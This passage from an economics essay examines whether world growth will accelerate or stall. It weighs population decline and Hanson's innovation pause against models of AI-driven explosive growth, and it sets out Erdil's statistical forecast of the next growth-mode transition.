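Philippon turns this into a hybrid model. Each year, a new technology has a small probability of resetting the increment to some percentage of current productivity. Suppose a reset to 2% comes every hundred years. Productivity then triples each century, and its growth rate falls from 2% to 0.7% before jumping back. Over many centuries, productivity grows exponentially at an average of 1.1% a year. For growth to accelerate, the resets must get larger, as they did from 0.35% in 1650 to 0.82% in 1830 and 3.26% around 1930.

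He estimates a 0.5% to 1% chance of a reset each year, which implies a roughly 20% to 40% chance of at least one in the next fifty years. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three events. On this account, an acceleration could still follow the present slowdown, but the slowdown does not make one more likely.

The jumps are also far smaller than the one Hanson expects, which would make growth more than a hundred times faster. The yearly increment rose about fourfold in 1830 and a little more than threefold around 1930. Philippon's evidence covers only the last four centuries, not the change from foraging to farming, so it cannot rule out a larger jump. But it shows that a new technology can transform an economy without making growth even ten times faster.

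### When population might peak

Further ahead, the population may start to fall. A population eventually shrinks if women have fewer than about 2.1 children each on average, the number needed to replace two parents and allow for early deaths. It can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below this level, because earlier high birth rates have left many people of childbearing age.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when world population will peak. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. In 2019 it had expected population to approach 11 billion around 2100. A 2020 forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation put the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064, followed by a fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. Hanson thinks the peak could plausibly come in about thirty years.

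The speed of the decline matters as much as its date. With 30 years between generations and fertility f, the time population takes to halve is

H = 30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1/f)

At a fertility of 1.48 children per woman, a population would halve about every 60 years. At 1.05, each generation is half as large as the last, so the population would halve every 30 years. South Korea and Hong Kong are already below 0.8, which would halve their populations about every 21 years without immigration.

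### Growth with fewer and fewer people

Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones asks what happens if the population shrinks instead. He finds that in standard models where people produce ideas, living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

His earlier equation shows why. Suppose technology is growing at a rate g₀ when population peaks, and the number of researchers then falls at a constant rate η. Each year's research effort is smaller than the last by the same percentage, so the total effort over all future time is finite. If φ is below 1, technology ends up at

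[1 + (1−φ)·g₀/η]^(1/(1−φ))

times its level at the peak. If technology is growing by 1% a year at the peak and population halves every 60 years, η is 1.16%. With φ at zero, technology rises by a further 87% and never goes beyond that. As φ approaches 1, it rises by about 140%. The question of whether discoveries make later ones easier, which matters so much when population grows, makes only a moderate difference when it shrinks.

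### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much progress remains. He assumes that the world innovates in proportion to its total output, so he can measure future innovation by adding up future output. For simplicity, he assumes the economy grows exponentially until it suddenly starts to shrink, and then shrinks forever.

Start both a growing and a shrinking economy with an output of 1 a year. If the growing one doubles every D years, its total output after T years is

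(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

If the shrinking one halves every H years, its total output over all future time is H / ln 2. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would produce as much innovation as the whole decline. Hanson takes D = 23.9 years, the average doubling time since 1980, and H = 60 years. Then 1 + H/D is 3.51, its base-2 logarithm is 1.81, and multiplying by D gives T = 43.3 years. If the decline starts in 30 years, about 73 years' worth of innovation remains.

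The next table applies the formula to the other forecasts of peak population, assuming as Hanson does that output peaks at the same time.

| Start of the decline | H = 30 years | H = 60 years | H = 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 years (Hanson) | 58 | 73 | 92 |
| 2064 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
| Mid-2080s | 86 | 101 | 120 |

Hanson expects no more than a century's worth of innovation, and perhaps only half a century's. With the United Nations' date, the total could be somewhat higher. He matches a population halving time of 120 years (H = 120) to a fertility of 1.68, but the formula that fits his other figures gives about 1.77. At 1.68, the population would halve in 93 years, and his starting date would leave about 85 years' worth of innovation.

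Under Hanson's main assumptions, 73 years is about three doublings of 23.9 years each. His earlier forecast allowed up to seven more doublings before the next growth mode. If both are right, population decline could stop the industrial economy from growing before it completes seven doublings, and a faster mode might never follow.

### How complete the pause would be

Hanson's argument is better as a forecast of a long slowdown than of a date when innovation stops, because the formula implies a more gradual change than the word "pause" suggests. Of the 43 years' worth of innovation that come after the peak, 28 come in the first 60 years. In Jones's model with φ at zero and the same numbers as before, technology would still be improving by 0.35% a year 60 years after the peak, about as fast as Philippon estimates for British productivity in 1650.

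A reader of Hanson's essay objected that he treats population as the cause of innovation, when historically innovation allowed population to grow. The reader thinks better institutions could produce more innovation even with only a tenth as many people. The essay had already said that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success.

But innovation need not depend on total output as closely as he assumes. If one person in 200 does research today, raising that to one in 25 would keep the number of researchers constant through three halvings of the population, or 180 years at H = 60. The extra researchers might be less productive, and an ageing population might not be able to spare them. Still, this could delay the slowdown by much longer than any of the disagreements about H would shift its estimated date.

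Another reader questioned why people should care about innovation per year. If the population halves, innovation per year halves too, but so does the number of people living through each year, so innovation per year of human life stays the same. This is a reasonable point about welfare, but it doesn't affect a forecast of growth in calendar time.

Fertility may also recover, as Hanson expects, though perhaps only after many centuries. It could happen sooner if some groups keep having many children and those children do the same. Suppose 1% of people at the population peak belong to groups that double every 30 years, while everyone else halves every 60 years. Population would then reach its lowest point after about 113 years, at 40% of the peak, and grow again. If many of these groups' children adopted the habits of the majority, the recovery would take longer or fail.

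Hanson states one exception to his forecast. Growth could continue if machines with human-level abilities become cheap enough to replace the missing workers before the decline has gone too far. He thinks developing them in time will be quite a challenge.

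## Artificial intelligence as the candidate for a faster mode

The machines that Hanson thinks could prevent an innovation pause are also the usual candidate for the next growth mode. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that a revolutionary speed-up in growth would require an unprecedented tool, and that machine intelligence at the human level or above "would do nicely". Electricity and computers transformed the economy without making it grow ten times faster, so the case for artificial intelligence (AI) has to depend on a feature they lacked.

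### Labour that output can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can increase it. Factories and power stations are accumulable, but since the demographic transition, economies have not used rising output to produce more workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labour was accumulable until that transition, which he dates to about 1880. Machines that could do any human job would restore the loop between output, workers and ideas, because output could pay for more machine workers, some of which would do research.

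Without such machines, extra capital eventually stops raising output. Davidson imagines handing out more and more laptops around the world. At first people get more done, but in the end nobody is left to use the new ones. Machines that could replace both the laptop and its user would remove that limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the same explanation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* for why earlier inventions are a poor guide to AI's effect on growth. They agree that a typical new technology, even a working fusion reactor, would probably not cause a jump in growth. But they argue that labour is the most important input to production and the main one that investment cannot increase.

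Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review that they revised in September 2025, give the simplest version. If machines can replace people completely, output is

Y = A·K + B·L

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of people, and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines do most of the work, output grows at about s·A minus wear and tear, where s is the share of output that their owners reinvest. If A is 1 and owners reinvest 30%, growth approaches 30% a year before wear and tear.

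If A stays fixed, growth settles at a new constant rate, which fits the mode model's definition of a successor mode. If technology keeps raising A, the growth rate keeps rising, as in the continuous model. AI could therefore end the present mode without showing which model of history was right.

### Hanson's slow and fast economies

Hanson was initially sceptical that one technology could do this quickly. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he analysed growth through the supply of and demand for investment. Technology determines which projects are possible and how well they pay, while people's patience determines how much they will invest at a given return.

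In his model, investors require a return r equal to their discount rate p, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per head, g. They receive only a fraction i of the total return A on a project, because other people copy its improvements or otherwise benefit. If a fraction s of capital goes into making more capital, and population grows at rate n, then

r = p + g = i·A and g + n = s·A

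Combining the two gives

A = (p − n) / (i − s)

The denominator shrinks to zero as s approaches i, so the return and the growth rate rise without limit. Hanson set i at 50%, somewhat arbitrarily, and n at 1.4%, its value in the 1990s. The first row below is his estimate for 1995, and the other rows follow from the equations.

| Share of capital used to make more capital | Total return on the worst project undertaken | Return to the investor | Growth per head |
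|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

In the slow part of this range, better technology mostly leads people to invest more, while their patience keeps the return nearly the same. In the fast part, investment is already close to the limit set by the world's wealth, so returns depend on technology.

A few excellent projects do not move the economy into fast growth. Investors race to start a promising project as soon as it seems worthwhile, which uses up the extra profit. Hanson's example is the early competition to supply the operating system for personal computers. Growth depends on the return on the worst project that anyone undertakes, so a technology has to improve nearly everything to speed it up. Hanson argued that even free electricity generation would have a minor effect at first, because most of the price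 of electricity pays for delivery.

Hanson extrapolated that the world might drift into the fast mode around 2150, when the ratio s/i would reach 100% if it kept rising at its past pace. The ratio had risen from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the extrapolation rested on only three usable data points, and that people might be saving more because saving had become safer. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic".

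It is also out of date, because Hanson inferred the ratio from growth rates instead of measuring saving, and population growth has slowed since. With population growth of 1% and the same 2% growth per head, his equations give 60%, a lower ratio than in 1995.

His conditions are more useful than the date. A machine that could do nearly any job would meet the most demanding of them, because nearly every project uses labour. One limited to office work would improve many projects but leave the others still dependent on human workers.

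### From factories to a doubling time

Hanson later estimated directly how fast such an economy would grow. In his reply in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he wrote that most factories need only a few months to make goods worth as much as the factory cost to build. If factories could make everything they need, including their workers, the economy could double every few months. At present it can't, because the human population takes decades to double.

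The figure for factories is probably too fast for a whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, and Trammell and Korinek put American output in 2024 at $29 trillion. The country therefore takes about 2.4 years to produce output worth as much as its capital, even with human labor. If it reinvested everything it produced, its capital would need about two years to double. A machine economy could do without many of the houses and roads in that total and could run its equipment day and night, but it would need several times today's output per dollar of capital to reach Hanson's figure.

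His earlier essay had based its estimate on past transitions instead. As Econlib (2008) quotes it, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and the doubling time would fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. These figures mix his two fits, as he later did in *Flexible Law Wins*. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three months to three weeks, so a range of a week to a month requires the six-year doubling time from his other fit.

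Erdil and Besiroglu make a more detailed calculation. In their model, labour can be human or digital, technology is fixed, and growth depends on the saving rate and the cost of a machine worker. They estimated that computing equal to a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, which gives growth of 30% a year if the economy saves 20% of its output. The other rows here follow from their formula, in which growth is proportional to the cost raised to the power −0.7. The rates are compounded continuously, with no allowance for wear and tear.

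| Cost of a machine worker | Growth per year at 20% saving | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12 years |
| $115,000 | 7% | 10 years |
| $15,000 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $1,500 | 150% | 6 months |
| $600 | 290% | 3 months |

The first row uses a higher estimate of the brain's computation. The second adds a spot-welding industrial robot, at about $100,000, to the $15,000 of computing. Whether growth only doubles or rises tenfold could therefore depend on physical work. Costs would also fall, since hardware prices had been halving every 2.5 years, but the whole calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain.

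### Two estimates of growth above 30%

Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss its high estimates of the chance of powerful AI this century. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. The economists in the survey he relied on were all at least 90% confident that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Davidson gave their forecasts limited weight because they did not specialize in forecasting so far ahead and the survey included no questions about AI.

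He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He based this on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a more than one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. In an appendix, he gave an overall estimate of about 30%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as the number of researchers grew more slowly, and he also found stagnation highly plausible.

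Erdil and Besiroglu went further two years later. They identified three ways in which AI could cause growth of this kind:

- **Increasing returns.** If output can buy every input, doubling the inputs doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. On existing estimates of how hard ideas are to find, growth accelerates even if doubling all physical inputs raises output by only about 60%.
- **A fast-growing workforce.** Machine workers could multiply quickly without any improvement in technology, as in the table above.
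- **A burst of automation.** Replacing people in most tasks could raise output enormously once, even if long-run growth then returned to normal.

A burst could meet the 30% threshold for some years without being a growth mode, because nothing would sustain the new rate.

They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth after AI had become able to do most work:

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
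|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The incentives to adopt it are very large | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could still grow about a thousandfold | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Delays beyond 30–40 years seem implausible | Unlikely |
| AI remains unreliable or unsafe | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research gets much harder | More machine workers would still raise output | Very unlikely |
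| Statistics miss the growth | Official estimates in rich countries show little bias | Unlikely |
| Customers prefer human work | The preference would have to cover much of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are still too far away | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they point out that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the industrial revolution. People smuggled out both, along with blueprints, from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But that was one country trying to keep an advantage over others. Governments that all feared the same technology might cooperate better, and the two authors accept that visible failures of AI could frighten people into cooperating.

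If "unlikely" meant a 15% chance and "very unlikely" 5%, and the nine objections were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeded. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because very capable machines would help to overcome several obstacles at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all tasks, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

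The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls both reports useful thought experiments with a limited method. This assessment is fair because the reports' models describe an economy that nobody has observed. Agreement among growth models is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them assume that output depends on a few inputs that investment can simply increase.

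### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek's revision makes the forecast depend on which work machines take over. Their main results are:

| What machines do | Assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No fixed resources, steadily improving technology | The growth rate rises exponentially |
| Production | Natural resources keep 5% of income, steadily improving technology | Constant, about 13 times the present rate |
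| Research only | Ideas get harder to find as fast as in the American economy as a whole | Constant, slightly higher than now |
| Research only | Ideas get harder to find more slowly | Hyperbolic |
| Both | A wide range of assumptions | Hyperbolic |

In the second row, growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share. If technology improves by 1% a year and the resource share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when capital earns a third of income. This is clearly a successor mode, but the speed-up of about thirteen times is much smaller than the 57 to 246 times that Hanson's past transitions suggest once his industrial rate is corrected.

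Automating only research has a much less certain effect. In the standard estimate for the whole economy, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. If machines did the research but people still had to produce everything else, technology would grow half as fast as the population. With the population growing by 1% a year, technology's growth rate would rise only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, and with a constant population it would still fall toward zero.

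Growth could be very fast before settling there. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as efficient as the brain. The computing power of those chips had been doubling every ten months. Research on that scale might also produce the robots needed to automate production, which would make a temporary acceleration last.

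Research on software may also behave differently from research in general. The computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has taken somewhat longer than a year to double. If this relation held after AI research was automated, better software would create more virtual researchers fast enough to keep progress accelerating. It might not hold, because some experiments must be run in sequence and some knowledge comes only from using a product in the world. Firms may also invest less in innovation if a rival can make each new product obsolete almost at once.

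### Tasks that hold back the rest

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) provides the model that most sceptics use. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and improving some of them raises output less and less if other essential tasks improve slowly.

Suppose making a product takes one hour of design and one hour of inspection. Machines halve the design time every year, while inspection always takes a person one hour. Workers who no longer design products move to inspection.

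| Year | Hours per product | Output (year 0 = 1) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.001 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

Design gets a thousand times cheaper in ten years, but output only doubles. The growth rate starts above the explosive threshold and falls almost to zero, even though the machines keep improving at the same pace.

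The reply is that the one-off gain can be much larger than this. If people have to do a share f of the tasks and machines make the rest almost free, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero if the proportions are fixed, as in the example.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
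|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 400 | 22,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on human work in 5% to 10% of tasks, with σ around 0.7. Even if that share were 25% and σ were one third, output would still rise eightfold. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, but substitution between tasks could be harder, and nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate. The formula also assumes unlimited machine labour. If AI could only multiply the work done on each task by ten, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

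The growth rate depends just as much on how long automation takes. A hundredfold gain means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, 26% if it takes twenty, and 12% if it takes forty. Average growth stays below 30% if automation takes more than about 18 years. In Erdil and Besiroglu's slowest case, automation takes 30 to 40 years, so average growth is below their 30% threshold, although they expect growth to be concentrated near the end, when machines remove the last bottlenecks.

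Coey gives another reply in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He expects firms to aim innovation at the bottlenecks, where it would pay most, whereas the model he discusses, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, assumes that new ideas raise productivity on every task together. Targeting bottlenecks should shorten delays, but a large reward doesn't guarantee a solution. The bottleneck argument is therefore a weak objection to a large rise in output over several decades, but a much stronger one to growth that keeps accelerating, which needs machines to take over nearly every essential task.

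### Looking for a small, fast sector

Hanson looked for a fast-growing sector behind industry. His search suggests testing AI in a similar way, by checking whether any part of it is already growing at roughly the faster mode's rate.

In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to growth, and after one more doubling it adds about ten. He thought the need for other inputs would probably make even this take-off less sudden than some people expect.

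AI revenue gives a rough idea of how far away that is. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, Sherwood News, 2026), and was reported at above $40 billion in August 2026 (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, The Business Times, August 2026). Annualised revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, reportedly exceeded $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters, August 2026).

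Together that is about $105 billion, a little under 0.1% of a world product of roughly $120 trillion at current prices. Reaching a tenth of the world economy would take about seven more doublings:

- At Christiano's pace of one to two years each, that takes until somewhere between 2033 and 2040.
- At OpenAI's recent pace of about eight months each, it takes until early 2031.

The sector is growing fast enough to meet the test for speed, but it is still far too small to affect world growth visibly. Even if all its revenue were new output, doubling every eight months would add only about 0.16 percentage points to annual world growth at its present size. If the pace continued, the two companies would reach 1% of the world economy around the end of 2028 and would then add nearly two points.

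However, revenue tends to overstate AI's contribution to the economy. It includes money that the companies pass on to chip makers and power suppliers, and some of it replaces spending on other software or on workers who then have to find equally productive jobs. The measure also leaves out other AI firms, which biases it downward.

Most fast-growing sectors slow down long before they reach a tenth of the economy. They sell first to the most eager customers and later depend on everyone else's budgets. They also need inputs that grow slowly. An AI company buys chips, buildings and electricity from an economy growing at about 3% a year, and will do so until machines can supply most of them. Falling prices can also shrink a sector's share of spending even as it transforms production. In the two-task example, design falls from half of total cost to almost nothing because machines improve it so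 quickly.

The economist William Nordhaus searched American data for wider signs of a coming acceleration, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. Davidson reports that five of Nordhaus's seven tests suggested no acceleration was coming, and the other two suggested one in roughly 2100. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, but Trammell and Korinek say that an update to 2025 leaves the conclusions unchanged. They also find little evidence of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computers.

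These tests are evidence against an acceleration already under way in production. They are weaker evidence against one that begins in research, which Trammell and Korinek note would give little warning in economic data. World growth in 2026 is about 3% by the International Monetary Fund's measure, slightly less than in 2025, which is consistent both with an acceleration that begins in research and with no acceleration.

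### When machines might match people

In the reply that contains the factory argument, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years. The reply is undated, but he describes GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems in the news, so it probably dates from the early 2020s. He had left physics for AI research after reading about impressive demonstrations in 1983, and concluded from the following decades that people are bad at judging how far away human-level AI is.

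His other reason was that AI's share of world income was tiny and rising very slowly. The share is still tiny, but OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in one year and then doubled again in less than a year. By his own indicator, a median of 2150 now looks too late, though we can't tell by how much from a few years of fast growth from a small base.

Other forecasts are much earlier. Trammell and Korinek cite a median of 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus, which in July 2026 listed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts, based on a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

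Much of the case for early dates comes from AI systems' progress on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Trammell and Korinek report that this length doubles about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but a later correction lowered some recent values. The tasks are mostly computer work, so the trend is better evidence about software than about the physical labour that a self-reproducing economy would need.

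In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and they raise wages by making other work more productive. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Machines may not even have to become much cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine that can do all human work is possible at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. But if a shrinking population stops technological progress first, and with it wage growth, the machine could stay too expensive indefinitely.

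Hanson's dates allow for this possibility. He expected a new growth mode within about a century, but his median date for the technology most likely to start it was later, and well after he expects population decline to begin slowing innovation. Under the shorter forecasts, human-level AI would arrive before that decline has gone far, and the larger uncertainty would be the cost and speed of automation.

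## What the transitions share, and how much a rule drawn from them can bear

A forecast based on artificial intelligence depends on what machines will be able to do. Another approach leaves the technology aside and looks at how often the growth rate has jumped in the past, and how much the economy grew before each jump. This approach requires the past jumps to have something in common.

### The transitions compared

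The figures below come from Hanson's CES fit, except for the lower industrial speed-up, which uses growth since 2000.

| | Animal brains to foraging | Foraging to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before the change | 34 million years | 224,000 years | 909 years |
| Doublings before the change | 16 (of brain size) | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Speed-up | 152-fold | 246-fold | 57- to 144-fold |
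| Time for the new mode's weight in growth to rise from 10% to 90% | unknown | 2,400 years | 430 years |
| The same, as a share of the old doubling time | unknown | 1% | 47% |
| Proposed mechanism | Hands and a large enough brain | Denser population, then food production overtaking foraging | Trade, coal, science and less dependence on land |
| Evidence | Fossils, which do not measure output | Guesses at population, and radiocarbon dates that conflict with them | Good for England, rough for the world before the nineteenth century |

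Each transition sped up growth around a hundredfold, and output doubled about eight times under hunting and about eight times under farming. Both economic transitions took less time than output took to double at the time. The transitions have little else in common. Farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other. Most people stayed about as poor as before under farming but became many times richer under industry.

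The similarity between the speed-ups may be partly an artifact of the data. Erdil, the forecaster who favors distinct growth phases, points out that the foraging phase may have begun around 200,000 BC instead of 2 million BC. By his rough figures, foragers' output would then have doubled about every 10,000 years, and farming economies would have grown only ten times as fast. If forager populations generally grew as fast as those in Wyoming and Colorado, farming economies grew only twice as fast.

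The number of doublings is more reliable because it depends on the economy's size at the start and end of a mode, not on the dates. But a tenfold error in the first population figure would add or remove 3.3 doublings.

We learn almost nothing extra from the short transitions. If a new mode grows a hundred times faster than the old one, it doubles a hundred times while the old one doubles once, so it will usually take over within a fraction of the old doubling time.

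### Counting the wait in doublings

In Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022), an entry in a contest for essays on AI progress, Erdil based a forecast on the number of times output doubles. In his preferred version, the present mode has the same chance of ending during each doubling, however many have already passed. If the rate is λ per doubling, the probability that the mode survives another x doublings is e^(−λx), so its length in doublings follows an exponential distribution.

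Nobody knows λ, so Erdil starts with a prior proportional to 1/λ. This treats a rate between 1% and 10% as just as likely as one between 10% and 100%. The record then narrows the range. With k completed modes and a total of S doublings observed, averaging over the possible values of λ gives

P(no transition in the next x doublings) = (S / (S + x))^k

Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, so k is 2 and S is 16.5. For one more doubling, the formula gives (16.5/17.5)² = 0.89, which leaves an 11% chance of a transition.

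That calculation leaves out the 9.2 doublings of the industrial mode up to 2000, which passed without a transition and so are evidence for a lower rate. Adding them raises S to 25.7 and lowers the chance of a transition in the next doubling to 1 − (25.7/26.7)², or about 7%. The chance is still about 7% if growth since 2000 is included.

Erdil used 8.9 and 7.5 doublings for the completed modes and at least ten for industry. His simulation gave a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings. The formula gives the same chance and a median wait of about 11 doublings. In his text, he instead uses a median of around seven, which comes from a simpler assumption of a fixed 10% chance per doubling.

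Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, in which extremely long modes are much more common. By the same method, the chance of a transition within two doublings falls to about 5%, and the median wait rises to roughly 175 doublings. After that many doublings, the economy would be more than 10^52 times its present size, while the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. He prefers the exponential distribution because the Pareto version gives so much weight to physically impossible growth.

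### Slower growth postpones the successor

If the wait depends on doublings, the date of the next transition depends on how fast the present mode grows. The table applies the formula from 2026, with S set to 25.7.

| World growth per year | Doubling time | Chance of a transition by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 20 years | 9% | 24% | 210 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 8% | 21% | 250 years |
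| 2.5% | 28 years | 6% | 18% | 300 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 5% | 15% | 370 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 3% | 8% | 740 years |

The chance of a transition per doubling is the same in every row, but the economy doubles fewer times in the century when growth is slow. Roodman gives 2.5% or less as the conventional growth forecast, and at those rates the chance of a transition before 2100 is less than one in five.

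On this model, a lasting decline in the industrial economy makes the next transition less likely as well as later. In Hanson's forecast of an innovation pause, output peaks in about thirty years, after 1.3 more doublings, and the chance of a transition before that peak is 9%. If innovation drives the transition instead of output, his forecast leaves about three doublings, and the chance is 20%.

A transition that depends on AI research could come sooner than a count of doublings in world output implies, though, because investment in AI has grown much faster than the world economy. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a related method in which Davidson counted trials of AI research, defining a trial in three different ways. His central estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, given that nobody had achieved it yet. Erdil thought the resulting timelines were similar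 to his own. Erdil's exponential model gives about a 5% chance of a growth transition between 2022 and 2036 if output doubles every twenty years.

### How much warning to expect

Erdil infers from the past transitions that signs of a new one appear less than half a doubling time in advance, which at present means less than a decade. He concludes that ordinary growth today should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a transition in the next century.

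The industrial revolution only just fits this rule. World growth was already speeding up in the sixteenth century, and the 400 years from 1500 to 1900 are a little under half of farming's doubling time. Nobody can date the first signs of the transition to farming well enough to tell whether it fits. Even if the rule holds, the lack of any sign now is some evidence against a transition in the next few years, because a change that close might already be visible.

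Recognising the cause in advance could be harder still. Erdil writes that industry was not growing especially fast in 1400, so few people could have guessed it would dominate the next phase. The signs were clearer later, once English coal use was growing much faster than use of other energy sources.

If a transition comes within the next hundred years or so, he puts the chance that AI causes it at around 65%. AI research is the only part of the economy where he sees both fast growth and a plausible way for that growth to spread to everything else. The remaining 35% is mostly for technologies that nobody has noticed yet. He also expects human-level AI to follow soon after a transition with any other cause, since even tenfold faster growth would greatly speed up research.

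### How evidence about AI changes the estimate

Erdil treats the 14% as a starting point for weighing other evidence. It equals odds of about one to six, so reaching even odds of a transition within two doublings would take evidence about six times as likely if the transition is that close as if it is not. In 2022, he thought the evidence fell far short of that. Progress in AI, considered apart from the historical base rate, seemed to him to point to a wait of two to five doublings.

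A factor of six does not require very strong evidence, and AI systems have improved a great deal since he wrote. Earlier dates require much stronger evidence. At 3% growth, the formula gives only about a 2% chance of a transition by the end of 2032, so raising that to even odds would take a factor of about fifty.

A commenter on the essay similarly argued that the historical record contains so little information about the time between transitions that the starting estimate is weak, and observations of AI could easily outweigh it. This is a good reason not to treat 14% as a firm limit, but anyone who departs from it still has to show that capable AI would speed up the whole economy.

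### Two cases and many possible lists

With only two completed modes, the rate at which modes end, λ, is very uncertain. Under Erdil's prior, and counting industry's 9.2 doublings, λ has a 90% probability of being between about 1.4% and 18% per doubling, so the average mode could last anywhere from 5 to 70 doublings. A prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely would raise the chance of a transition in the next doubling from 7% to 11%, although both priors are supposed to be neutral.

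The assumption that the chance of a mode ending stays constant is also doubtful. If the lengths of modes followed an exponential distribution, two of them would be as close as 8.9 and 7.6 doublings only about 8% of the time. The closeness could be a coincidence, or modes might end after a fairly regular amount of growth. But the industrial mode has already grown by more than that amount, so the evidence for regularity is poor too. One reader called Erdil's choice of distribution somewhat arbitrary and asked why he had not fitted a power law, which would put the next transition around mid-century.

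The results also depend on which modes a forecaster counts. Hanson's four-term sum adds the unexplained mode with a 58-year doubling time, and Hanson cites earlier work that models the move to cities as another transition. Roodman reports an older list from the French author François Meyer, who in 1947 dated upswings in human development to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. Meyer used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to explain why the upswings became more frequent, an argument Roodman calls pseudoscientific.

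In the next table, the doublings for Meyer's list are rough estimates from the population and output totals used in earlier sections.

| Completed modes | Doublings in each | Doublings since | Chance in the next doubling | Median wait in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and farming | 8.9, 7.6 | 9.2 | 7% | 11 |
| Animal brains, hunting and farming | 16, 8.9, 7.6 | 9.2 | 7% | 11 |
| Hunting, farming and the unnamed mode | 8.7, 7.5, 3.2 | 6.3 | 11% | 7 |
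| Periods between Meyer's upswings | 4, 2, 1.5 | 7.5 | 18% | 4 |

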